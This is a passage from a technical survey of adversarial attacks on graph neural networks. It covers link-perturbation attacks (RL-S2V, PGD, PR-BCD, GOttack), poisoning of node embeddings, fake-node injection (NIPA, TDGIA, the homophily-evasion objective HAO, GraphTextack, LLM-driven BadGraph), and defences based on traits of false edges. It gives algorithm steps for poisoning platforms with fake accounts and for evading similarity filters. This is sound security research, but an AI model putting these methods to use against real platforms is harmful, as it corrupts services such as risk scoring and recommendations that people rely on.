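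The results on a second group of targets, which the attacker could not query, are more informative. On Cora, RL-S2V lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, while the best deletions would have lowered it to 70.8%. RL-S2V therefore did about 55% of the possible damage, compared with 19% for random deletions. On Finance, it did 93% of the possible damage. It had evidently learned something about which links matter that carried over to other nodes.

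Dai and colleagues allowed only one deletion because most nodes have few links, and removing more might change a node's true class. They tested added links on another task, in which a network counts the connected components of a random graph and the correct answer is easy to check after every change. In one setting, with graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, the attack reduced accuracy from 98% to 49%.

RL-S2V is an evasion attack because the victim's weights stay fixed while the attacker collects rewards. To use it for poisoning, the attacker would have to retrain a model before computing each reward. At the four seconds per training run assumed earlier, 100,000 rounds would take more than four days.

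### Poisoning node embeddings

DeepWalk, one of the models attacked in the Nettack and Metattack experiments, uses random walks along the links to learn a vector, called an embedding, for each node. The operator can then use these vectors to classify nodes, predict missing links or do something else. An attacker who doesn't know the intended task has no classification loss to increase. Meta-gradients also fail, because sampling a random walk is not differentiable.

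*Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) avoids both problems by using an earlier result. Under certain assumptions, DeepWalk is equivalent to factorising a matrix that records how often two nodes occur near each other on a walk, and the attacker can calculate this matrix directly from $A$. The best $K$-dimensional vectors keep the matrix's $K$ largest singular values, and the remaining loss is the square root of the sum of the squares of the others. The attacker can therefore use the graph alone to calculate what the loss would be after retraining, so the bilevel problem becomes an ordinary single-level one.

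Calculating the singular values anew for each candidate link would still take too long. They depend on the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the problem $Au = \lambda Du$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. Bojchevski and Günnemann estimate how each eigenvalue moves when the attacker adds or removes the link between $i$ and $j$:

$$\Delta\lambda \approx \Delta w_{ij}\,\big(2u_iu_j - \lambda\,(u_i^2 + u_j^2)\big).$$

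Here $\Delta w_{ij}$ is 1 for an added link and −1 for a removed one, and $u_i$ is the entry for node $i$ in the eigenvector, scaled so that $u^\top D u = 1$. Suppose an eigenvalue is 0.5 and both nodes have the entry 0.1. Adding a link between them raises the eigenvalue by $0.02 - 0.01 = 0.01$. If the entries are 0.1 and −0.1, the link lowers it by 0.03. The first term comes from the link itself, and the second comes from the higher degrees of its two ends. The plain gradient handled this degree effect badly in the Nettack example.

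The attack computes the eigenvectors once, on the clean graph. It then scores a random sample of 20,000 absent links, about 0.5% of all pairs on Cora-ML, and every existing link except one per node, which it sets aside. Scoring takes a few seconds. The attack then makes the highest-scoring changes all at once, because recomputing the eigenvalues after changes brought no benefit.

The formula leaves out a logarithm that DeepWalk's matrix contains, and the attack uses upper bounds instead of the singular values. The attack's scores still had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual loss for 20,000 random candidates on Cora-ML, compared with only 0.11 for a gradient-based version of the same attack.

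Retraining DeepWalk on PolBlogs with 6% more links lowered classification performance by more than 23%. The effect on Cora-ML was smaller, at most about 5% more damage than the strongest simple rule. A targeted version, which also estimates how the eigenvectors change, caused 78% of the nodes on Cora-ML to be misclassified with a budget of $d + 3$, compared with 34% for random changes. For this version, the attacker has to know that the operator will classify nodes, and trains a classifier in advance.

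There is little evidence that the general attack transfers to a GCN. Deleting 250 links from Cora-ML lowered the GCN's F1 score, a measure of classification quality, by 3.3%, but deleting 500 lowered it by only 2.3%. A simple rule that deletes the most central links lowered it by 6.3% and 0.6%, respectively. These erratic figures probably reflect chance more than the attack's quality.

**Optimality conditions instead of eigenvalues.** Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, start from the same matrix factorisation but attack link prediction, and they use gradients. They let each entry of $A$ take any value between 0 and 1 and need to know how the learned vectors respond when the entries change. Like Mei and Zhu, they get this from equations that hold exactly at the learner's optimum. Let $Z$ be the matrix that DeepWalk factorises,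 $X_i$ the vector of node $i$, and $Y_j$ a second vector that DeepWalk learns for each node in its role as a neighbour on a walk. At the optimum,

$$\sum_{j}(Z_{ij} - X_iY_j^\top)\,Y_j = 0, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac{\partial X_i}{\partial Z_{ij}} = \Big(\sum_{j'} Y_{j'}Y_{j'}^\top\Big)^{-1} Y_j,$$

where the sums cover the entries of row $i$ that are not zero. The method fails for a GCN but works here because finding $X_i$ for given $Y$ is an ordinary least-squares problem. The chain rule then links the attacker's loss to $X$, $X$ to $Z$, and $Z$ to the links. After the gradient steps, the attacker adds the absent links whose values have come closest to 1, or deletes the existing links whose values have come closest to 0.

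This calculation treats the vectors $Y$ and all degrees as constants, so it omits the effect that the second term of Bojchevski and Günnemann's formula captures. Because absent links can have a gradient of zero, Sun and colleagues give each of them an initial value of 0.001.

The attack nevertheless did great damage to link prediction on Cora. The test mixes real links with an equal number of false ones, so guessing gives an average precision of about 0.5. Adding 300 links, roughly 6% of the total, lowered DeepWalk's average precision from 0.917 to 0.503, while adding 300 random links had no effect. LINE's fell less, from 0.909 to 0.766. Deleting 300 links lowered DeepWalk's only to 0.835.

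The attacker can also try to make one particular link look likely, for example so that a platform recommends a product to a user. A simple rule did this about as well as the optimisation. It links the two nodes to the nodes ranked most important to them by personalised PageRank, a score based on random walks that keep returning to a chosen starting node.

In Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack on link prediction, removing links did more damage than adding them, but Sun and colleagues found the opposite. The two papers used different target pairs and different pools of candidate links, and either difference could be the reason.

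### Adjusting all links together

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, also turn links into continuous values, but they attack a GCN. They give each of the $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of nodes a variable $s$ between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the pair as it is and 1 changes it completely. An absent link then has the weight $s$ and an existing link the weight $1 - s$. This is called a continuous relaxation, because it allows values between the two that the original problem permits. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), has three parts:

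1. Compute the gradient of the attack loss for all variables and move each of them a step in the harmful direction.
2. Project the result back onto the budget. Repeat both steps 200 times.
3. Treat the final values as probabilities, draw 20 random sets of changes, and keep the most harmful set that respects the budget.

The projection finds the nearest permitted point. It first sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If the results add up to more than the budget, it instead subtracts the same amount $\mu$ from every original value before applying these limits, and a bisection search finds the $\mu$ that makes the total equal the budget. Suppose the budget is one change and a step has produced the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 for four candidate changes. The positive values add up to 1.8, which exceeds the budget. With $\mu = 0.3$, the values become 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, which add up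 to 1.

If these were the final values, a random draw would contain only the first change with probability $0.6 \cdot 0.6 = 0.36$ and only the second with probability $0.4 \cdot 0.4 = 0.16$. It would contain both with probability 0.24, in which case the attacker would discard it for exceeding the budget. Twenty draws would nearly always include each change on its own at least once, so the attacker could compare their actual effects.

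Nettack's greedy search missed the best combination of three changes in the worked example. A relaxed search adjusts all changes together and can reduce one that it increased earlier. It also evaluates the gradient at many values between 0 and 1 instead of extrapolating from 0 to 1. It can still get stuck in a local optimum.

The table shows the share of test nodes that a GCN misclassified after Xu and colleagues changed 5% of the links. The greedy attack is Metattack's search without retraining the surrogate.

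| Attack | Cora, fixed weights | Citeseer, fixed weights | Cora, retrained | Citeseer, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% | – | – |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% | – | – |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% | – | – |
| Meta-Self | 22.7% | 31.2% | 29.6% | 39.7% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.0% | – | – |
| PGD, margin loss | 27.8% | 37.1% | – | – |
| Min-max, cross-entropy | 26.4% | 34.1% | 30.8% | 37.5% |
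| Min-max, margin loss | 26.0% | 34.7% | 30.5% | 39.6% |

PGD did 1.4 to 2.8 points more damage than the greedy search when the model's weights were fixed. Meta-Self did the least damage of the gradient-based attacks in that setting, but it did much more after the model was retrained. This fits the earlier finding that most of Meta-Self's effect comes from bad weights.

**When the victim retrains.** The min-max version is meant for a victim who adapts to the changed graph. If $f(s, W)$ is the attack loss, which is lower the more the model errs, the attacker solves

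$$\min_{s}\;\max_{W}\; f(s, W).$$

The attack alternates between training the victim for 20 steps on the current graph and moving the link variables one step against the victim's new weights. This takes less computation than Metattack, which computes a meta-gradient for every change.

The min-max attack is also a cruder model of poisoning. In the formula, attacker and victim pursue opposite goals on the same nodes, whereas a real victim trains only on the labelled nodes and the attacker cares about the others. The attacker also treats the victim's weights as constants each time it computes a gradient, so the attack uses up-to-date weights but ignores how a link will change them. In the one-weight example from the previous section, its gradient would be zero.

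After retraining, the min-max attack beat Meta-Self by about a point on Cora but lost to it on Citeseer by 0.1 to 2.2 points, depending on the loss. Xu and colleagues warn that this comparison is not quite fair, because the retrained weights come from the alternating procedure and may be poorly trained, which would add errors unrelated to the false links. The case for min-max as a poisoning attack is therefore weak, although PGD is a strong evasion attack.

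### Sampling links on large graphs

Like Metattack, PGD needs a variable for every pair of nodes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) shows how quickly this becomes impossible as graphs grow. The table compares the memory needed to store every entry of the adjacency matrix with the memory needed to store only the existing links.

| Graph | Nodes | All entries | Existing links only |
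|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,800 | 36 MB | 0.17 MB |
| Pubmed | 19,700 | 1.56 GB | 1.8 MB |
| arXiv | 169,300 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers100M | 111 million | 49 PB | 32 GB |

A GCN can work with the last column because absent links contribute nothing to its sums. An attacker who wants to add links needs gradients for the absent ones, so the calculation must contain a variable for each of them. An attack also has to hold several of these full matrices in memory at once, so in practice it takes about 20 GB on Pubmed.

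The final set of changes, however, is tiny compared with the number of pairs. Geisler and colleagues use this fact in an attack called projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD):

1. Draw a random block of $b$ pairs of nodes and set their variables to 0.
2. Take a gradient step for these pairs only, and project onto the budget as in PGD.
3. Replace the pairs that the projection has set to 0 with newly drawn ones. If more than half the block is still above 0, replace the lowest half.
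4. After a fixed number of rounds, stop drawing new pairs and fine-tune the remaining variables.
5. Round the result at random, as in PGD.

Memory now grows with the block size $b$ instead of $N^2$, but most pairs never enter a block. On the Products graph, an attacker who used a block of ten million pairs and replaced half of it in each of 500 rounds would cover about 2.5 billion pairs, less than 0.1% of the total. This can be enough because the attacker only needs a sufficient number of very harmful links, not the most harmful ones.

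On Cora-ML, with a budget of 10% of the edges, the sampled attack (PR-BCD) was as strong as the full one (PGD). PR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, and PGD reduced it to 66.2%. The block size matters more on larger graphs, where a small block weakens the attack unless the attacker runs more rounds.

Geisler and colleagues also changed the loss. Two years before GraD, they noticed the same flaw in cross-entropy and found that it gets worse on large graphs with small budgets. Ignoring nodes that were already misclassified made a greedy attack on Pubmed about twice as damaging but hardly helped PGD. In PGD, the gradient no longer kept those nodes misclassified, so the projection reduced the links responsible and the nodes became correct again. They instead used the hyperbolic tangent of the margin, $\tanh(\max_{c \ne c^*} z_c - z_{c^*})$, where $z_c$ is the score of class $c$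 and $c^*$ is the true class. Its gradient is largest at the decision boundary and shrinks on either side, so the attack keeps pushing misclassified nodes until they are a safe distance from the boundary.

Training a model on the arXiv citation graph and attacking all its nodes together took less than two minutes on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory. On Products, changing about 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, roughly what a network that ignores the edges achieves. The memory figures imply that Products has about 62 million edges, so the attacker would have to change about 1.2 million of them.

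Attacks on single nodes scaled to Papers100M, a graph with 111 million nodes. The attacked model was PPRGo, which is built for large graphs. It collects information in one step from the nodes with the highest personalised PageRank scores for the target, instead of passing information along the links layer by layer. PPRGo needs only the target's row of these scores to classify it, and the attacker can update that row with a formula after changing the target's links. About 90% of the attacks succeeded when the number of link changes equalled a quarter of the target's links.

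Nearly all these experiments test evasion attacks in which the attacker knows the model and its weights. To test poisoning, Geisler and colleagues computed changes against a trained model, then retrained the model on the changed graph, as in the Nettack experiments. The next table gives the share of single targets that a GCN misclassified, with the budget given as a fraction of the target's links.

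| Graph | Budget | Fixed weights | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 0.25 | 38% | 46% |
| Cora-ML | 0.5 | 65% | 79% |
| Citeseer | 0.25 | 42% | 53% |
| Citeseer | 0.5 | 66% | 78% |
| arXiv | 0.25 | 92% | 82% |
| arXiv | 0.5 | 100% | 99% |

Retraining made the attack stronger on the two small graphs, although the changes had not been optimised for retraining, and somewhat weaker on the large one at the smaller budget. For single targets, changes computed against fixed weights therefore remain effective after retraining on graphs of up to 169,000 nodes. The attack on all nodes of Products shows that a trained model is fragile at that scale, but not how much accuracy an operator would lose by training on the changed graph. The damage may not survive retraining, since links chosen with Metattack's first-order approximation were harmful for fixed weights but did little damage after retraining.

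### Choosing candidates by their position

PR-BCD draws its candidates at random, while *GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) narrows down its candidates by their position in the graph. It uses graphlets, which are small connected patterns of two to five nodes, such as a triangle, a star or a path. The 30 possible graphlets contain 73 distinct positions, called orbits. In a star of five nodes, for example, the centre is one orbit and the four outer nodes share another. Counting how often a node occupies each orbit describes its surroundings without using features or labels.

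GOttack connects the target to nodes associated with orbits 15 and 18. Orbit 15 is the end of a path of five nodes, and orbit 18 is the end of the long arm of a fork. These nodes make up 24% of Cora, 22% of Citeseer and 9% of PolBlogs, so considering only them removes at least three quarters of the candidates. If a graph has no such nodes, the attacker can use the corresponding positions in smaller patterns.

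Alom and colleagues support this choice by examining which nodes two earlier gradient-based attacks, FGA and SGAttack, pick on their own. On Cora, 60% of FGA's first changes and 51% of SGAttack's involved nodes from this group. On PolBlogs, where the group makes up only 9% of all nodes, the shares were 38% and 52%. The pattern is weaker on Citeseer, where the share was 20% for FGA, slightly less than random selection would give, and 37% for SGAttack.

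Their theoretical explanation is that these nodes lie far from the rest of the graph, so a random walk takes a long time to reach them, and a link to one connects the target with a remote region. But the theorem concerns walking times, not classification errors, and a two-layer GCN uses only information from within two hops of the target. The GCN's weighting may be a simpler reason. Nodes at the end of a path or arm probably tend to have few links, and a neighbour with few links gets a large weight in the target's sum.

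In tests on five datasets, GOttack caused an average of 68% of the targets to be misclassified with five changes, compared with 67% for PR-BCD and 61% for Nettack. Against a GCN, PR-BCD had the best result in 10 of 25 tests and GOttack in 8. GOttack's clearest advantage was against GraphSAGE, a model that samples neighbours, where it came first in 13 of 20 tests. GOttack's inventors reported these figures, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* has since compared it with Nettack and other attacks under common conditions. Using position in the graph to find harmful links is thus simple and works about as well as optimisation on small graphs, but counting the patterns takes a lot of computation, and more as the graph grows.

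## Adding fake nodes instead of changing links

Most of the attacks described so far assume that the attacker can add or delete links between other people's accounts. On a real platform, the attacker would have to break into those accounts or the database, or persuade members to change their contacts. Opening a new account is much easier. *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes poisoning a graph by node injection, in which the attacker adds new nodes and their links without changing existing links.

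Their conference paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Node Injections* (2020), gives the example of a financial platform that rates its users' risk. An attacker signs up fake accounts and sends friend requests, which many real users accept because they want more influence. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) similarly note in *TDGIA* that it is easier to publish a fake paper that cites a published one than to change the published paper's references.

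Unlike a citation, a friendship needs the other person's consent. As with Nettack, the experiments assume that the attacker can create every link they want.

### What the attacker chooses

The attacker adds rows and columns to the two matrices that describe the graph:

$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} A & B \\ B^\top & C \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{pmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{fake}} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The original $A$ and $X$ stay unchanged. The attacker chooses the links between real and fake nodes ($B$), the links among the fake nodes ($C$), and the fake nodes' features. In a poisoning attack, the attacker can also use the fake nodes to add false labels to the training set. This is plausible if users state their own class, such as their profession, but not if the operator checks and labels accounts by hand.

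The budget for fake nodes limits their number and their links, and often the range of their feature values, so percentage budgets are hard to compare with those for link changes. If an attacker adds 5% more nodes, each with the average number of links, the graph gains about 10% more links, because each existing link is included in the link counts of two nodes.

### NIPA, step by step

Sun, Wang and colleagues call their attack NIPA (node injection poisoning attack). Like RL-S2V, it uses reinforcement learning:

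1. Add the fake nodes without any links. Give each one the average features of the real nodes plus random noise, and a random label.
2. Pick a fake node.
3. Pick any other node, real or fake, and link the two.
4. Choose a new label for the fake node.
5. Train a classifier on the changed graph. The reward is +1 if its error has risen since the previous step and −1 otherwise.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the link budget is spent, then start another round from the clean graph.

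Three neural networks learn from the rewards to make the choices in steps 2, 3 and 4. Each network estimates the total future reward of a choice, with rewards counting 10% less for every step of delay. Splitting the decision, as in RL-S2V, reduces the number of scores the networks must compute from 6.1 million to about 3,400 with 281 fake nodes on Cora-ML.

The classifier in step 5 is the attacker's own, so NIPA does not have to query the victim. Unlike RL-S2V, NIPA also takes retraining into account, but this makes it slow. With 281 fake nodes, the budget on Cora-ML is about 1,600 links. At the four seconds per training run assumed earlier, one round would take almost two hours, and the attack needs many rounds. Zou and colleagues left NIPA out of their experiments because it could not handle large graphs.

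The reward is crude because it is the same whether a link causes one more error or fifty. Sun, Wang and colleagues chose it because accuracy often changes little from one step to the next, which would make learning from the raw differences unstable. The 2019 paper measures the error on validation nodes and the conference paper measures it on training nodes, yet both report identical results.

### What NIPA achieved

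The experiments use Citeseer, Cora-ML and Pubmed, and the number of fake nodes added is 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the number of real nodes. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN trained on the poisoned graph. In the random attack, the fake nodes have random links and labels. The gradient attack chooses links by their gradient but leaves the labels random.

| Attack | Fake nodes | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
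|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 77.3% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| NIPA | 1% | 70.1% | 79.0% | 82.4% |
| NIPA | 2% | 68.1% | 78.4% | 81.0% |
| NIPA | 5% | 66.3% | 74.6% | 76.5% |
| NIPA | 10% | 62.0% | 69.8% | 69.0% |
| NIPA, random labels | 10% | 63.0% | 72.1% | 70.4% |
| Gradient | 10% | 66.9% | 76.2% | 75.5% |
| Random | 10% | 71.5% | 75.6% | 77.0% |

NIPA did the most damage on every graph, but much of that damage can be done without learning. On Cora-ML, random fake nodes alone lowered the model's accuracy by 9.7 percentage points, compared with 15.6 for NIPA. The false labels probably explain this. The operator trains on 10% of the real nodes, so adding labeled fake nodes equal to 10% of the graph makes half of the training set fake. Choosing the labels instead of drawing them at random lowered accuracy by only 1 to 2 more points, less than the variation between runs.

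According to both papers, the fake nodes are present only during training. If so, all the measured damage comes from bad weights, as most of Metattack's does. The result is therefore weak evidence about fake nodes that stay in the network and influence predictions directly.

NIPA does not seem stronger than Metattack for the same number of links. With 5% fake nodes, NIPA increased the number of links in Cora-ML by about 10% and lowered accuracy by 10.8 points, while Metattack's Meta-Self variant lowered it by 17.9 points by changing 10% of the links. The comparison is rough because the experiments split the data differently, but NIPA also had the advantage of giving its fake nodes false labels.

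Sun, Wang and colleagues argue that the poisoned graphs still look natural. With 10% fake nodes, the power-law exponent of Cora's degree distribution fell from 1.89 to 1.84, and the number of triangles rose from 1,558 to about 1,612. But a rough calculation from the exponents suggests that even 1% fake nodes would exceed Nettack's limit on degree changes by a factor of about 100.

The features make the fake nodes even easier to detect. Sun, Wang and colleagues describe these features as similar to those of real nodes, but they add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the average. In a graph where each feature is 0 or 1 and most words are rare, the noise is much larger than the average and makes nearly half of the values negative. The researchers left the design of better features to future work.

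### TDGIA: choosing weak targets, then features

TDGIA does optimise the features, but it is an evasion attack. Zou and colleagues designed it for the setting of the KDD-CUP 2020 competition, where attackers could add up to 500 fake nodes, with at most 100 links each, to a citation network of about 660,000 papers. They could not see the victim model or the labels of the nodes they had to attack.

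The attack first decides which real nodes to link to. It gives each target $v$ with $d_v$ links the score

$$\lambda_v = \frac{k_1}{\sqrt{d_v\, d}} + \frac{k_2}{d_v},$$

where $d$ is the maximum number of links per fake node, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are fixed weights. The first term approximates the weight that a GCN gives to a new neighbour, and the second is the weight in a model that takes a plain average. With $d = 100$, a target with four links scores 0.05 on the first part and 0.25 on the second, while a target with 100 links scores 0.01 on both. The attack also favours targets that a surrogate model still classifies correctly with high confidence.

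It then adjusts the fake nodes' features by gradient steps to minimise

$$\max(r + \ln p_v,\, 0)^2,$$

averaged over the targets. Here $p_v$ is the surrogate's probability for the target's presumed class and $r$ is a constant. Once $p_v$ falls below $e^{-r}$, the loss is zero and the attack stops spending effort on that node. This avoids the problem with cross-entropy that GraD later addressed in Metattack. TDGIA adds the fake nodes in batches and repeats both steps for each batch.

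Zou and colleagues tested TDGIA against the 12 best defences submitted to the competition. The average accuracy, weighted toward the most robust models, fell from 68.6% to 60.5%. The best competition attack had lowered it by 3.7 points. With the same limits on fake nodes, TDGIA lowered the weighted accuracy of seven other models from 71.3% to 58.5% on the arXiv citation graph and from 95.6% to 88.1% on Reddit, a graph of forum posts. In the competition setting, linking to weak targets reduced accuracy by nearly twice as much as spreading the links evenly.

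### Why injection can do more harm than new links

Chen, Yang and colleagues prove in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* that injecting nodes can do at least as much damage as changing links when both attacks have the same budget and the model is linear with fixed weights. Instead of adding a link between a target $u$ and another node $v$, an attacker can create a fake node $w$, link it to both, and choose its features so that the prediction for $u$ changes as much as the link would have changed it. The attacker can then increase the damage by adjusting the features of $w$ further, whereas the features of the real node $v$ are fixed.

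This result depends on a budget that counts one fake node as one changed link, although the fake node in this construction brings two links and a new set of features. The proof also covers only evasion, so it doesn't contradict the weaker results for NIPA, which poisons the model and does not optimise features.

### Homophily as a test of whether fake nodes stand out

The freedom to choose features also makes the fake nodes easy to spot. To mislead the model, the attack pushes their features away from those of the target, until they resemble no normal neighbour. Chen, Yang and colleagues measure this with a form of homophily based on features, since the attacker does not know all the labels:

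$$h_u = \mathrm{sim}\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}},\; X_u\Big).$$

The sum combines the features of $u$'s neighbours, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. Injection lowered this measure far more than adding links did. A defence that removes links between dissimilar nodes can therefore block most of the attack.

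Their remedy is to include homophily in the attacker's objective:

$$\min_{G'}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(G') - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|V_{\text{fake}}|}\sum_{w \in V_{\text{fake}}} h_w.$$

They call this the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO). The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about blending in.

A small example shows the trade-off. A target has the features (1, 0), where the first number supports its true class and the second a wrong one. The attacker links it to one fake node whose feature vector $(x_1, x_2)$ has length 1. The fake node pushes the target toward the wrong class by $x_2 - x_1$, and its similarity to the target is $x_1$. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} = x_1 - x_2$, the attacker's best choices are as follows.

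| $\lambda$ | Best fake features | Similarity to the target | Push toward the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0 |

If the operator removes every link with a similarity of 0 or less, the first two attacks have no effect. The third attack passes the filter and does about a third of the damage the first would do without one. In the last row, the attacker blends in so well that the attack has no effect.

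In the experiments, the homophily term restored much of the attacks' strength against such filters. The table gives the accuracy of the best filtering model on each graph. The Computers graph links products that customers bought together. "Random links" means that the attack optimised only the features.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Computers | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 74.9% | 93.2% | 70.8% |
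| Random links | 83.1% | 74.7% | 84.9% | 68.2% |
| Random links, with HAO | 52.6% | 69.1% | 79.3% | 55.4% |
| TDGIA | 83.4% | 74.8% | 88.3% | 64.5% |
| TDGIA, with HAO | 57.0% | 60.9% | 74.8% | 49.4% |
| No attack, model without links | 61.8% | 65.6% | 84.1% | 52.5% |

TDGIA had almost no effect on Citeseer without the term. When the term was added, even the best filtering model did worse on all four graphs than a network that ignores the links. Models that combined several kinds of protection held up better, and the best of them still reached 79.5% on Cora against TDGIA with HAO.

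The term makes the attack somewhat less damaging to models without a filter, as in the example. Averaged over all the models tested on Cora, however, it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6 to 6.3 points, depending on the attack. HAO is therefore most useful to an attacker who expects the operator to filter links. All these results are for evasion, and the poisoning attacks discussed here do not include such a term.

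Low homophily comes from optimising the injected nodes' features, not from injection itself. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tests an attack that injects real users from other graphs without changing their features. Homophily hardly changed, and no attacked test graph had lower homophily than the graphs already in the training data. A simple homophily threshold would therefore not have caught the attack.

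### Attackers who only see predictions

TDGIA needs a surrogate model, which may differ greatly from the victim. In *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao and Zhang criticise injection attacks for relying on knowledge of the victim's architecture. G²A2C, an evasion attack from 2023, avoids the need for this knowledge by learning from the victim's outputs, as RL-S2V does. One part of the program chooses the features and links, and another estimates how useful each choice will be.

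Many attacks fix a fake node's features before choosing its links, so the two may not work well together. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) addresses this with a method that always links each fake node to the target first. A learned policy then chooses any further links the budget allows.

### When the features are text

A real attacker writes text, such as a profile or an abstract, rather than setting the node's features directly. Many newer systems use a language model to turn such text into a feature vector, which a graph neural network combines with the neighbours' vectors. An attack that optimises the vector directly may arrive at features that no readable text would produce. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Black Box*, instead have a language model write the fake nodes' text and select text that disrupts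 homophily around the target.

GraphTextack, by Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2025), in *GRAPHTEXTACK*, is a poisoning attack on such systems. It adds one fake node at a time and uses an evolutionary search to decide on its links and class:

1. Create a set of random candidates, each with links to real nodes and a class. Sample the fake node's features from those of real nodes in that class.
2. Add each candidate to the graph and query the victim model. Score it by how much the model's confidence changes within two hops, plus the fake node's PageRank, a measure of how central it is.
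3. Keep the best candidates, combine the links of one with those of another, and make some random changes.
4. After several generations, add the best candidate to the graph permanently and start on the next fake node.

Like Nettack, the attack keeps the model's weights fixed during its search, and the victim retrains only afterwards. The score also counts any change in confidence, even if the model becomes more certain of a correct answer. The attack samples features for its fake nodes from real ones, so it copies the features of an existing paper or product rather than writing new text.

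The table gives the accuracy after training on the poisoned graph. The victim is One-for-All, a model that combines language-model features with a graph neural network. The simple rule in the last column links fake nodes to well-connected real ones.

| Graph | Clean | GraphTextack, 1% | 3% | 5% | Best rival, 5% | Simple rule, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0% | 74.0% | 65.8% | 62.0% | 62.6% | 72.4% |
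| Pubmed | 71.7% | 60.8% | 48.4% | 42.1% | 43.1% | 51.0% |
| WikiCS | 76.3% | 71.7% | 64.6% | 61.4% | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| arXiv | 75.4% | 72.0% | 68.2% | 66.6% | 66.7% | 69.3% |
| Products (sample) | 83.5% | 79.0% | 74.3% | 69.1% | 69.5% | 75.3% |

GraphTextack lowered accuracy by 9 to 30 points with 5% fake nodes. It beat the best competing attack by at most about one point, and did less damage than that attack on WikiCS. On Cora, the best competing attack was Nettack, adapted to inject nodes. On Pubmed, the simple rule did about 70% as much damage. The paper gives two accuracies for the clean Pubmed graph, 71.7% and 76.2%, so the size of the drop there is uncertain.

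The paper's comparison favours injecting fake nodes over altering existing data. The most damaging of three attacks that edit the text of existing nodes still left 74.4% accuracy on Cora, about the same as adding 1% fake nodes. PR-BCD left 74.8% after changing 5% of the links. However, adding 5% fake nodes changes roughly twice as many links as PR-BCD did, and PR-BCD was designed for evasion rather than poisoning.

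BadGraph, from *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also changes both links and text, but it edits existing nodes instead of adding fake ones. It is an evasion attack that does not need to query the victim model. For each target node, a separate graph neural network selects the nodes least similar to the target. A language model then removes the target's link to its most relevant neighbour and adds a link to the least related of the selected nodes. It also picks a keyword from the new neighbour's text and rewrites the target's title to include it.

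Chen, Wang and colleagues report performance drops of up to 76.3%, for both graph neural networks and language models that classify nodes directly. These drops occur partly because the attack rewrites the item it wants the model to misclassify. Its instructions specify a title that fits the new neighbour's category, and a paper with such a title may really belong in that category. The attacker also needs control over the target's own text and links, a requirement that node injection was meant to remove.

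## What harmful edges have in common, and the defences built on it

Any attack on the links adds false ones or removes real ones, changing a few per cent of the total. If the false links share a visible trait, the operator can remove them before training without knowing which attack produced them. Several early defences work this way, so their success depends on how reliably such traits identify false links.

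### Which edges Metattack changes

Zügner and Günnemann sorted the changes that Meta-Self made on Cora-ML by the classes of the two nodes involved.

| | Nodes of different classes | Nodes of the same class |
|---|---|---|
| Link added | 71.4% | 9.4% |
| Link deleted | 3.9% | 15.3% |

In total, 86.7% of the changes lower homophily by linking nodes of different classes or separating nodes of the same class. DICE lowers homophily with every change, but it raised the GCN's error far less than Meta-Self did. Zügner and Günnemann therefore conclude that this pattern does not explain the damage.

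The percentages are also close to what random changes would give. If the seven topics were equally large, six out of seven random pairs of papers, or 86%, would have different topics. Of the links that Meta-Self added, 88% joined papers on different topics. About 80% of the links in a smaller version of the graph join papers on the same topic, and so did 80% of the links that Meta-Self deleted. An attacker who ignored the topics and made four additions for every deletion would produce almost the same table.

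Zügner and Günnemann also looked at where the added links lie in the graph, comparing how far apart the two nodes had been before, how many links the nodes had, and the links' betweenness centrality (how many shortest paths run through a link). None of these measures clearly separated false links from real ones. Meta-Self was only slightly more likely to connect nodes that had few links and were far apart.

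*Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It compares links changed by Metattack and Nettack with unchanged links on the averages of ten structural measures, and reports that the changed links have clearly higher values for several kinds of centrality. It recommends such measures for detecting attacks. The two results can both be right, because a detector has to classify individual links, and two groups can differ on average but still overlap too much for that.

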